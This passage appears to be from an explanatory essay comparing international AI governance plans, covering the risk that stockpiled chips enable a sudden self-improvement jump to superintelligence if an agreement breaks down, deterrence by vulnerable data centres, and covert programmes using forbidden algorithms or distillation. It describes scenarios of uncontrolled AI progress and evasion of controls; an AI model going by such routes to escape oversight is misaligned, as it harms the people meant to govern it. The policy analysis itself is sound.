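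Forethought compares this stock of chips to dry tinder. If the deal broke down, AI systems could start improving AI software on all that hardware at once. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times faster. A breakdown in 2033 would then produce superintelligence 25 times faster than without the plan, and one in 2040 about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year without the plan might take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033, or less than a day after one in 2040. Many more countries and companies would also have the means to start the process.

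Plan A would deter violations by having each side place its data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the attack, because it would lose its own data centres too and the violator might already have copied its new model elsewhere. The added danger is small for someone who thinks uncontrolled AI development would almost certainly end in disaster, but it matters more to someone who puts that risk at 10%.

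Two servers are far too little hardware for a breakout of this kind. But Plan A would also require companies to publish the new algorithms they discovered, and a consortium would then forbid the dangerous ones. A hidden programme could still use the forbidden algorithms, so the scenario's g would stay high even though every law-abiding developer had stopped.

Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop the growth of hardware and let software improve slowly. That leaves less hardware available for a sudden jump in capability, but Forethought admits that better software is likely to leak to covert projects. It suggests tighter security, a preference for methods that only work on large clusters, and software designed to run badly on hardware outside the approved projects. Methods that need large clusters would help most against a programme with 16 chips, if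 researchers can find them. Distillation would still be a problem, because it can transfer some of a large model's skill to a small one after the large model has been trained.

MIRI's draft would restrict both hardware and research, so it should leave less potential for rapid AI progress if the restrictions ended than limiting only one would, though it wouldn't remove the potential that already exists. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that a country could break the agreement quickly by using the chips it still had. They write that if governments dismantled those chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose instead to keep the chips under inspection so that people could go on using today's models.
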